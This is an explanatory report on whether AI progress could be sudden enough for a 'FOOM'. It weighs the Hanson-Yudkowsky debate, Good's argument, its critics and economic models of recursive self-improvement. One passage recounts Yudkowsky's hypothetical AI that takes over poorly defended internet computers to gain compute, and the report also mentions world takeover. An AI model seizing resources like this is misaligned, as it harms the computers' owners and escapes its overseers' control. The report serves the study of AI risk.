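# Could AI progress be sudden enough for a "FOOM"? The evidence, and the comparison with known physical risks

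## What FOOM means and what is in dispute

FOOM is a scenario in which one artificial intelligence (AI) system, or one project building such systems, goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months at most, and in some versions days, mainly because the AI improves itself. Nobody has observed this happening. Some AI researchers want governments to prepare now, because people would have little time to notice and correct a mistake. Others regard FOOM as a sixty-year-old speculation that distracts from dangers that have already caused harm.

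AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, suggests that the word "FOOM", which is not an acronym, imitates the sound of a substance expanding instantly to a huge volume. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized it in a blog debate in late 2008, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson titled one of his posts that November "AI Go Foom". A commenter on the forum post *anti foom stop trying to make your cute pet name the thing* could find no earlier use, and was unsure whether Yudkowsky had coined the word.

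Hanson, the sceptic of the two, summarised Yudkowsky as arguing that a machine that can rewrite its own code gets better at improving itself as it gets smarter, so a single computer might go within days from below human intelligence to clever enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied, in what he admitted was a rush, with the slightly different claim that when an AI feeds its ideas back into its own design, the curve is "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM (above that threshold)".

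Usage has loosened since. AISafety.info treats FOOM as more or less a synonym of "hard takeoff", and the introduction to Naam's *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) does not distinguish it from "fast takeoff". Related terms are not standardised either. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) collected the terms that 28 publications used between 1965 and 2026 and found that most appear only once.

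### How AI systems get built, and where AI can help

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. In training, a computer repeatedly feeds the network text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. The biggest training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at universities, policy institutes and AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers then train the network further. In mathematics and programming, for instance, the network attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and the network learns from the attempts that worked.

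AI systems can improve through more compute, better data or better algorithms. Compute is the computing power used to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas. Algorithms are the methods by which the network learns. Researchers track progress in algorithms as algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. If a new method matches last year's result with half the compute, efficiency has doubled.

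Finding such a method takes experiments. A researcher codes an idea, trains one small model with the change and one without it, compares the two, and then has to guess whether the gain will hold in a model thousands of times larger. These experiments need chips too, often the same ones the company wants for training or serving customers.

AI can now help with much of this. It writes code, and Anthropic says the AI share of its approved code was over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also generates training data. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, mentions two older examples. A 2016 project used AI to find better procedures for adjusting a neural network's numbers, and a 2022 project used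 it to find a faster way to multiply matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in a neural network.

Other steps are harder for AI to speed up. AI can help to design a chip, but manufacturing it and building the data centre around it still takes years. A training run can take three months, even if AI speeds up the research around it. OpenAI's GPT-6 also fails at some research debugging tasks that experienced people finish in hours or days.

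This is why most of the current argument concerns software. A company can put an improved AI to work on the next improvement almost at once, without first building a factory, and can run many copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at research, at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, where such companies now employ thousands. They also describe four frictions that could slow progress: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute and data that may not grow as fast, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes take time. The main technical question about FOOM is how these forces balance, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on it preliminary and sometimes mixed.

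### What counts as self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which in turn help to build better ones. It doesn't require a program that edits its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that runs through human researchers, AI agents, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together. The loop is recursive if the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. Showing that AI does a large share of the work is not enough to establish that the loop is recursive.

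Ord uses the term for the whole range, from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains fizzle out. Companies use it less consistently. According to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, some count any contribution AI makes to the development of AI, while others mean a fully autonomous process. Anthropic's June 2026 essay on the subject used the strict definition, an AI that designs and develops its own successor, and concluded that "we are not there yet". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic's is about a fully autonomous process and Thickstun's is about people using AI to help build AI. This report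 uses the broad meaning unless it specifies the autonomous version.

### Four properties in one word

FOOM combines speed, suddenness, locality and a particular cause. It is easy to defend one of these with evidence for another.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the phrase in 1965, gave no timetable. Some later authors reserve it for singular growth, which mathematically reaches infinity at a finite date. Chan and colleagues' definition doesn't require growth that extreme.

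Progress is sudden when it jumps well above the previous trend. Such a jump is usually called a discontinuity, and its size is measured in years of progress at the previous rate. If scores on a test have risen by five points a year and a new system scores fifty points higher, that is a ten-year discontinuity. It may still be far from FOOM if the test is narrow or the system remains worse than people at most things.

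Progress can also be fast without being sudden. The AI researcher Paul Christiano is well known for predicting a "slow takeoff", which he defined in 2018 as one with a full four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote about the subject in 2008, so even in the "slow" scenario the economy would grow at several times its normal rate, and then faster still, without a sudden jump. According to AISafety.info, Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely.

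Locality is the claim that one project pulls away from all others. An intelligence explosion might happen without a runaway leader if rivals copied each other's methods and the whole industry sped up together. Much of the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about locality. Both expected very fast change eventually, but Hanson expected many parties to share in it, partly because he thought useful knowledge in farming and industry had spread too easily for one group to keep the gains.

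Speed and locality interact. Ord points out that a faster loop widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. If progress ran at ten times today's pace, a three-month lag, a modest disadvantage now, would amount to two and a half years of progress at the current rate. Whether the lag stays at three months depends on how well the leader keeps its secrets and on who has the chips.

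Finally, the definition of FOOM includes self-improvement as the main cause, but this part, too, can be separated from the others. According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky himself has come to think that ordinary improvement of AI by humans may produce big enough leaps before self-improvement does. Recursive improvement can also be gradual. Better computer chips run better chip-design tools, which help engineers design better chips, and this loop has continued for decades without any one chipmaker suddenly pulling far ahead of the rest of the world.

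AI research may already contain a gradual feedback loop of its own. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. If it is right, the feedback loop has roughly doubled the pace of progress, which is a large effect but far smaller than compressing years of progress into months.

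### The critics' complaints, and the kinds of evidence

Critics object that no AI system has ever made a jump of the kind FOOM requires. They also argue that there is better evidence for the dangers of asteroid impacts, large eruptions, pandemics and nuclear weapons, because people know them from records and physics.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) makes the first complaint forcefully, arguing that there have been "exactly zero instances" of the phenomenon in the sixty years since Good proposed the idea. The paper's main evidence is that AI performance has improved smoothly as compute and data have grown by more than six orders of magnitude, and that human researchers produced every major advance in the design of AI systems between 2023 and 2025.

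These facts bear on different properties. The smooth curves are good evidence about suddenness, but they relate performance to resources that people supply, so they provide little evidence about what happens when AI does the research. The human origin of the advances bears on the cause, and the evidence on this has changed since El Louadi wrote in November 2025. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This does not demonstrate a sustained, autonomous loop, so El Louadi's narrower point still holds.

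Sixty years without a jump is limited evidence against a FOOM, because for most of that time no AI could do any AI research. If, as Yudkowsky argues, an AI has to reach a certain level before the self-improvement loop takes off, then believers and sceptics would both expect no jump before that level, and its absence until then would not favour either view. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) puts the critical point where AI becomes better than top human engineers at improving its own capabilities. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

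None of this supports FOOM. A threshold that nobody has crossed can easily be used to explain away a lack of evidence, so people who believe in FOOM need an independent reason to think that the threshold exists and is within reach.

With asteroids the situation is quite different. Astronomers can count craters, track orbits and work out a base rate, that is, how often impacts of a given size have happened, and use it to estimate the chance of another. FOOM has no past cases and therefore no base rate of its own. People who want to estimate its likelihood have to piece the estimate together from other material, and a piece that is solid for one purpose may be worthless for another:

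- Theoretical arguments, beginning with Good's, give reasons why self-improvement might run away or peter out. They can establish that something is possible, and rarely how likely it is.
- Mathematical models work out what follows from stated assumptions. Some of them produce self-sustaining acceleration, which continues even if people, compute and other outside inputs stop growing.
- Estimates from data try to put numbers on those assumptions, above all on how much extra progress extra research effort buys.
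- Historical records of other technologies, and of AI itself, provide a base rate for sudden jumps, though hardly any of those jumps came from a technology improving itself.
- Tests and company data are the most direct evidence about what AI contributes to AI research now. The companies hold most of it, choose what to publish and have products to sell.
- Surveys and forecasts record what informed people expect. Their expectations rest largely on the same arguments and data, so adding them to the pile risks counting the same evidence twice.
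- Hazard science supplies the other side of the comparison, and it is not all of one kind either. Geologists can count past eruptions in layers of ash, but nobody can count past wars between nuclear powers that ended in a full nuclear exchange.

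## The theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion and its critics

The argument that AI could make itself more capable in a runaway process predates any AI able to do research. I. J. Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, a "baby Newton". They would teach it about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good wrote that science would "unquestionably" develop explosively at that stage.

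Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that many authors date to 1965, gave the version that people now quote. An ultraintelligent machine, in his definition, is one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Written out with its unstated steps, the argument runs:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
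3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. The gains do not shrink, and the rounds do not lengthen, so much that the process stalls.
6. So there would be an intelligence explosion.

If one grants the first step, the other early steps are fairly solid. People designed the original machine, so a better designer should be able to improve on their work, provided that better designs exist. Ord points out that Good left the repetition in step 4 implicit. Good also left out step 5, and the word "unquestionably" is not justified there.

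Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, that successor designs one that is 5% better, the next gain is 2.5%, and so on. Every machine builds a better one, as Good said, yet none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. If each gain stays at 10%, the fiftieth successor is more than a hundred times better than the first. Steps 1 to 4 are true of both series. Even with steady gains, progress is slow if each round takes years.

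An explosion is also not yet a FOOM, which has to be sudden and to stay with one project. Good argued for neither.

### Yudkowsky's threshold

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky tried to explain why AI progress would explode rather than fizzle. He compared a saver who spends the interest on a bond, and so gains the same sum every year, with one who reinvests it and gains a growing sum. In his analogy, human researchers who improve AI are like the first saver, because their own brains stay much the same, while an AI that improves AI is like the second. He thought such a loop would almost always either peter out or go FOOM, because only a very finely balanced law of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace people could follow. He called that narrow range the "soft takeoff keyhole".

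Yudkowsky illustrated the boundary with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new splits that each split causes. Every chain of splits dies out if k is below 1, but the reaction grows by itself if k is above 1. Fermi calculated that k would pass 1 between the pile's 56th and 57th layers. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) uses this example to argue that a k of 0.9994 and a k of 1.0006 have completely different consequences, even though the numbers are almost the same. At 0.9994, one initial split leads on average to about 1,700 in total (1 divided by 1 − k) before the chain stops, while at 1.0006 the expected total has no limit.

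But the pile is a poor illustration of speed, because its intensity doubled only every two minutes once it had passed the threshold, and Fermi let it run for 28 minutes. Passing the threshold meant the reaction would keep growing. Its speed depended on how far k was above 1 and on the time between one split and the next, and nobody knows the equivalent of either number for AI.

Yudkowsky acknowledged another weakness of the analogy: neutrons split atoms in the same way every time, but an AI can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so it has to invent something new on each round. He still thought it made sense to ask, at a broad level, what the AI's average multiplication factor was. One reader of the post objected that Fermi could use a precise model to predict what layer 57 would do, whereas Yudkowsky had not shown where Hanson's reasoning went wrong.

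Yudkowsky also expected a few discoveries to matter far more than the rest. He used "insight" to mean knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. He predicted a jump when an AI understood the theory of AI well enough to rewrite a textbook on it.

A sudden supply of compute might have a similar effect. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that the changes it has already thought of will take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Even if 10,000 times the compute made the AI only ten times as effective, every later improvement would run on the larger system, and its previously slow self-improvement might pass the threshold.

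Readers soon challenged Yudkowsky's claim that AI was unlikely to improve at a speed people could keep up with. He had written that nobody could predict the course of a hard takeoff quantitatively, so a commenter called Phil asked how he could rule out one that took six months. Yudkowsky answered that one can estimate the size of a target without knowing where a particular asteroid will go, and that the speeds people can keep up with are a small part of all possible speeds. Phil seems right to reply that the process does not start at a random speed. People do the early work at a human pace, and for some time afterwards the AI still relies on the human economy for its parts.

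Another reader returned to the savings equation, dy/dt = my, where y is capability and m is the growth rate. The equation allows any value of m, including every rate between slow and fast, so the reader asked why not estimate it. Without an estimate, the keyhole argument rests only on an intuition that moderate values of m are unlikely.

### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the problem into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosopher's critique of the whole idea, sets it out like this:

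rate of improvement in intelligence = effort applied ÷ resistance to improvement

Bostrom defines "optimization power" as design effort weighted by its quality, and "recalcitrance" as the effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. With those definitions, the formula can hardly be false. It is much like saying that the number of bricks a team lays in an hour equals the work it does in that hour divided by the work per brick. The important question is how recalcitrance changes as AI improves, and the formula doesn't answer it or define a unit of intelligence.

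The possible answers lead to very different futures. In the table, effort rises in proportion to intelligence, I, because the AI does the work:

| As intelligence (I) rises, resistance | Rate of improvement is proportional to | Intelligence over time |
|---|---|---|
| falls as 1/I | I² | reaches infinity at a finite date (singular growth) |
| stays the same | I | grows exponentially |
| rises as I/log I | log I | grows barely faster than a straight line |
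| rises as I | a constant | grows in a straight line |
| rises as I² | 1/I | grows ever more slowly |

In Bostrom's most dramatic scenario, the resistance to further improvement falls in inverse proportion to the AI's intelligence. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. These figures assume that the developers alone could have doubled the AI's intelligence in 18 months, that they keep up the same effort throughout, and that the AI's own contribution to the work starts out equal to theirs.

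Bostrom argued that resistance would fall by appealing to Moore's law, the long-running pattern in which computer hardware doubled in capacity every couple of years or less. If a system doubles every 18 months while people put in constant effort, each further unit must be getting easier to gain. Thorstad rejects both the use of hardware growth as a measure of intelligence and the assumption of constant effort. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The chip industry also had to do far more research to keep the doublings coming. Thorstad's argument is stronger here, because the history of chips, if it shows anything about AI, suggests rising resistance.

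Bostrom had other reasons for expecting low resistance, including bigger datasets, more hardware and the chance that only one software insight is missing. Thorstad accepts that data and hardware would help, but sees no reason to think they would keep helping through many orders of magnitude. He regards the appeal to a missing insight as a restatement of the original hope.

### Whether intelligence carries over into design

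François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, disputed the starting point of Good's argument in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In his own summary, reproduced in the blog post *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he argues that intelligence is situational. A brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and the environment is what currently limits human intelligence. An ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense may therefore be an incoherent idea, and improving only the machine's "brain" might achieve little.

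To support his argument, Chollet noted that children who grow up without human contact do not develop normal human intelligence. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result showing that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems, and concluded from it that there is no such thing as general intelligence.

Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017); MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded under another name. "All possible problems", he pointed out, consist overwhelmingly of problems with no pattern in them, and the real world is full of patterns. He illustrated this with ways of predicting a coin:

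- A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for one particular biased coin and bad for most others.
- Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads at (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about two-thirds. It can learn almost any bias within a few hundred tosses.
- A person can also notice a repeating sequence, such as heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule would miss.

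No method on the list works in every conceivable world, but each is more general than the one above it. Good's argument requires only this kind of generality. As for the children, human infants have almost always grown up among other humans, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could manage without them, but engineers might still be able to build one.

Yudkowsky's reply works against the theorem, but he said explicitly that he was answering Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an explosion. He also did not show that greater intelligence brings a greater ability to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Chalmers had tried to show this in 2010, claiming that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in that ability. His example was Alan Turing, whose fairly small advantage in intelligence over an average person allowed him to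 design a computer, while the average person could design nothing of importance.

Thorstad objects that the Turing example is a single observation from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He also argues that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. If so, a rise in general ability does not guarantee an equal rise in the ability to improve AI, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

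### Whether the gains keep up

The computer scientist Edward Felten disputed the word "unquestionably" in a January 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, using the example of computer chess. Over more than 30 years, computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess players' strength, rose in a nearly straight line. Felten asked whether progress in designing machines might follow the same pattern.

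If the rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence at time T is roughly proportional to T log T, which grows only slightly faster than a straight line. A machine whose intelligence rose from 10 units to a million would improve itself only six times as fast as before. Felten thought it very plausible that machine design has such diminishing returns, though he acknowledged that nobody can know for sure.

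Ord replies that Elo is a logarithmic scale. It is based on an underlying measure of strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Each extra 100 Elo points multiplies those odds by about 1.8, so the same 30 years of chess progress can be described as linear in Elo or exponential in strength. Thorstad makes an argument like Felten's from a wider set of tasks, including Go, protein folding and weather prediction, where exponentially more compute has brought roughly linear gains. He invites defenders of the intelligence explosion hypothesis to propose better measures, but they have not agreed on one.

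Yudkowsky had given a different answer in 2008. He argued that a program that searches through chess moves needs exponentially more computing for each step up in rank, but human players seem to rise steadily with hours of study because they learn the game's regularities. On this account, the program's returns to computing are logarithmic because its method is crude, and a more intelligent system would not face the same limit.

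Neither answer settles the dispute. Exponential growth in strength is not evidence of increasing returns when compute is also growing exponentially, and nobody has established which scale is right for measuring the ability to design AI. Felten needed only one plausible exception to refute the claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. He argues that replacing human researchers with AIs would not help, because the difficulty comes from the ideas that remain, not from who is looking for them.

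Ideas do get harder to find, but the AI workforce looking for them would also grow. Suppose each doubling of AI's efficiency takes 50% more work than the last and also doubles the AI workforce. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third less than 7. If each doubling instead takes three times the work of the last, they take 12, 18 and 27 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only when the workforce grows faster than the work required. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an explosion already include diminishing returns.

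Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks limit recursive improvement, as does Chollet. In a clip from an interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet calls recursive improvement "absolutely a real thing" but says that it typically does not explode, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Thorstad gives the example of a computer program in which nine-tenths of the work can speed up without limit and the rest can't speed up at all. The whole program can then become at most ten times faster.

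A tenfold limit is a serious obstacle to growth across many orders of magnitude, but it would still allow a decade of progress in a year, which Chan and colleagues would count as an intelligence explosion. The strength of the bottleneck argument therefore depends on which claim it is used against. Thorstad uses it against the extreme claim that intelligence will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

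Thorstad calls that claim extraordinary, meaning improbable before considering the evidence, and concludes that its defenders must provide strong evidence for it. As a cautionary example, he cites world population, which grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model projected it would reach infinity by 2026. The United Nations projection he cites shows it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. This is a fair warning against extending an accelerating curve indefinitely, and it is fair to demand strong evidence from anyone who, like Good, treats an explosion as certain. That demand has less force against the more modest claim that AI might produce years of progress in months. The burden of proof also gives readers who don't already share Thorstad's low initial probability little reason to adopt it.

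### Whether one project would keep the gains

In the 2008 debate, Hanson focused mostly on the step from an explosion to a FOOM. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools improve one another so quickly that it works on them in private until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He then asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

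The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team had shown a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. He understood the coming technology years before almost anyone else and had a skilled team working on this kind of loop. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed without displacing anybody.

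Hanson doubted that a few more key ideas would have saved the project. He argued that useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He listed factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. The gap widens when design is "lumpy", meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices, and narrows when information leaks, because rivals copy what works.

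Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought that this, together with cumulative advantage, in which early wins help bring later ones, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. The distinction is reasonable, because a computer mouse makes an engineer a little quicker without changing the engineer's mind, whereas improving an AI that does research improves the mind doing the research. Hanson was not convinced that AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

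Their underlying disagreement was whether AI progress comes from a few large insights or from thousands of small improvements that spread to other projects. A few large insights may let the project that has them first pull far ahead, whereas no project gets far ahead for long if progress comes from small improvements that spread. Hanson's examples make the second view more plausible for tools in general, but one failed team from the 1960s is weak evidence about a technology that can do the research itself. Even if he is right, his argument counts against FOOM but not against an intelligence explosion.

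### Whether slower gains would come first

Christiano accepts more of Good's argument than the other critics do, and his definition of a slow takeoff includes some that are very fast by ordinary standards. The forum post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes him as saying that people who work on AI safety roughly agree that progress has "probably exploded" by the time AI reaches human level. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about the period before that. He expects AI that is "merely very powerful" to come before AI that is incredibly powerful, probably by years, and expects the world to have changed a great deal by then.

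His reasoning also shows that Good, who began with a machine that already surpasses people at everything, left out the stages leading up to it. Before there is an AI that can make research a hundred times faster, there will probably be one that can make it twice as fast, and before that one that can make it 10% faster. Most technologies develop like this, because they combine many small innovations and work tolerably well with some of them missing. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to build and sell the weaker versions. A sudden jump therefore needs a separate argument that self-improvement hardly works below some level of ability and works very well above it.

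Yudkowsky's example of Fermi's pile has a threshold of this kind, but the pile's behaviour also changed measurably before reaching it. Each time Fermi's team drew the control rod out a little further, the radiation rose and then levelled off. One initial split leads to about 10 in total when k, the average number of new splits each split causes, is 0.9, to 100 when it is 0.99 and to 1,000 when it is 0.999. Someone measuring the radiation would therefore see the pile become far more responsive before the reaction ran away. If AI research approached a threshold gradually, developers should similarly see each improvement lead to more further improvements than the last.

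The exception would be a system that crossed the threshold in a single step. This makes Yudkowsky's claims about insights and sudden supplies of compute especially important, because if he is right, there might be few signs beforehand. Christiano's picture is more likely if progress comes in small pieces, as Hanson thinks.

Christiano's gradual scenario would give more warning signs than a sudden one, but not necessarily more time. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that if AI speeds up research on the way to human level, it reaches that level sooner than it would in a sudden scenario, other things being equal.

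### From possibility to size

Argument alone can establish that an intelligence explosion is possible but not guaranteed, because this requires only one coherent way for it to happen and one for it not to. Most of the critics concede that it is possible. Thorstad says that his objections do not make it physically impossible, and Felten leaves the question open.

The theoretical argument has also helped identify the quantities that would decide the matter: how much better at AI research a more capable AI becomes, how quickly further improvements get harder, how long each round takes, how much of the work resists speeding up, and how soon rivals learn what the leader knows. But theory alone can't determine how large these quantities are. In the fishing example, the only difference between speeding up and slowing down was whether each doubling took one and a half times the work of the last or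 three times, and reflecting on the nature of intelligence can't show which is true of AI.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) similarly proposed that the debaters write down explicit curves for the returns on investment in intelligence, so that each side could state which models it thinks history has ruled out. But Ord shows that even good measurements of these returns over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth without strong assumptions about the curve's shape beyond that range.

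## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

Economists have since written down explicit curves of the kind Yudkowsky asked for. Most of their models adapt Charles Jones's 1995 model, in which ideas get harder to find, so technology keeps growing at a steady rate only if the number of researchers grows too. These models show what would have to be true for an intelligence explosion to happen, but they can't prove that one will.

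### From research effort to r

The standard model has two main quantities. A is software efficiency, the amount of AI work a company gets out of each unit of compute, and L is the amount of research labour. Software improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where dA/dt is the gain in A per unit of time and δ (delta) is a constant for the general productivity of research. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a team of constant size would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, that percentage shrinks as the software gets better.

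So far the researchers are people, and progress slows down if their number stays the same. Now suppose that AI can do all of the research. Labour then equals the company's compute, C, multiplied by A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting C × A in place of L, with C fixed, gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

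where the growth rate is the percentage gain per unit of time. Better software now has two opposite effects: it adds researchers, and it leaves them with harder problems. Chan and colleagues compare the two effects with the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. This is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. There are three regimes:

- **r below 1:** progress fades. Efficiency still rises, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
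- **r exactly 1:** the two effects cancel out, and efficiency grows exponentially at a steady rate.
- **r above 1:** progress accelerates, and each doubling takes less time than the last.

The reason r = 1 is the dividing line is easiest to see if nobody duplicates effort, so that λ is 1 and β is 1/r. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(1 − 1/r). Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but the AI workforce has also doubled, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. At r = 1, the work and the workforce both double, so each doubling of efficiency takes the same time. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

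| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per doubling, relative to the last | 2.69 times | 2 times | 1.59 times |
| Time per doubling, relative to the last | 1.35 times | the same | 0.79 times |
| Second doubling | 8.1 months | 6 months | 4.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 19.7 months | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 87 months | 6 months | 0.75 months |
| Ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) | about 27 years | 5 years | about 26 months |

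With r = 1.5, the infinitely many doublings after the tenth would all fit into another three months, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite after about 29 months.

But r determines only whether progress speeds up or slows down. The pace also depends on how long the first doubling takes. If it took one month instead of six, the 29 months would shrink to about five. This is a real possibility if the AI workforce starts out far larger than today's human one, as the research group Forethought expects in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Duplicated effort slows progress. With r still at 1.5 but λ at 0.5, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and the 29 months become 55.

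A FOOM also requires the acceleration to last. Five doublings at r = 1.5 take about 20 months, compared with 30 months at a steady pace. If r then fell below 1, a 32-fold gain would have arrived only about ten months early, which would probably not count as a FOOM. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1, because software will run into computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

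### When AI does only part of the work

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which needs no growth in outside inputs, that also covers the present, when people and AI do research together. In the paper's baseline model, this acceleration occurs when a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases dA/dt, the rate of improvement, by more than 1%. This percentage response is called an elasticity. The paper calculates it by representing AI research as a network of causes and effects, multiplying the elasticities along each feedback loop, and adding the results.

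Suppose that 1% better software makes later improvements 0.3% larger because researchers can build on it. It also makes the AI 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability adds 0.4% to the rate of discovery. The gain in capability then contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8%, so the total is 1.1% and progress accelerates by itself. If each 1% of capability added only 0.3%, the total would be 0.9% and progress would fade unless people supplied more researchers or compute.

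So a large speed-up from AI is not necessarily self-sustaining. If an AI tool doubled every researcher's output but never got any better at helping them, research would speed up once, and ideas would then keep getting harder to find as before. Whether the speed-up sustains itself depends on how much extra research each further gain in capability brings. Even full automation isn't sufficient, because AI could do all the research and still have an r below 1, a possibility Good's argument leaves out.

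Other loops run through the economy. A company with better AI earns more, buys more chips and uses them to build better AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this loop with one in which progress in each research sector helps the others. In the paper's model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to singular growth within six years. Economic loops therefore make an explosion possible in cases where software alone would not cause one. But they are slower, as Cunningham and colleagues note, and an explosion that takes six years to build up gives much more warning than a FOOM.

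The standard model includes only one of Chan and colleagues' four frictions, diminishing returns, which it represents with λ and β. It leaves out processes that take time, limits on compute and data, and tasks that are hard to automate.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

In the standard equation, every improvement helps with the next one instantly. In practice, researchers have to design a change, test it and often train a new system before the change can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one full round the generation time. It corresponds to the time between one split and the next in Fermi's pile.

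If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, growth can't be singular, however much each round achieves, because reaching infinity by a given date would take infinitely many rounds. If every round takes at least a month, for example, at most 29 rounds fit into the 29 months of the example above. Each makes a finite improvement, so the result is finite.

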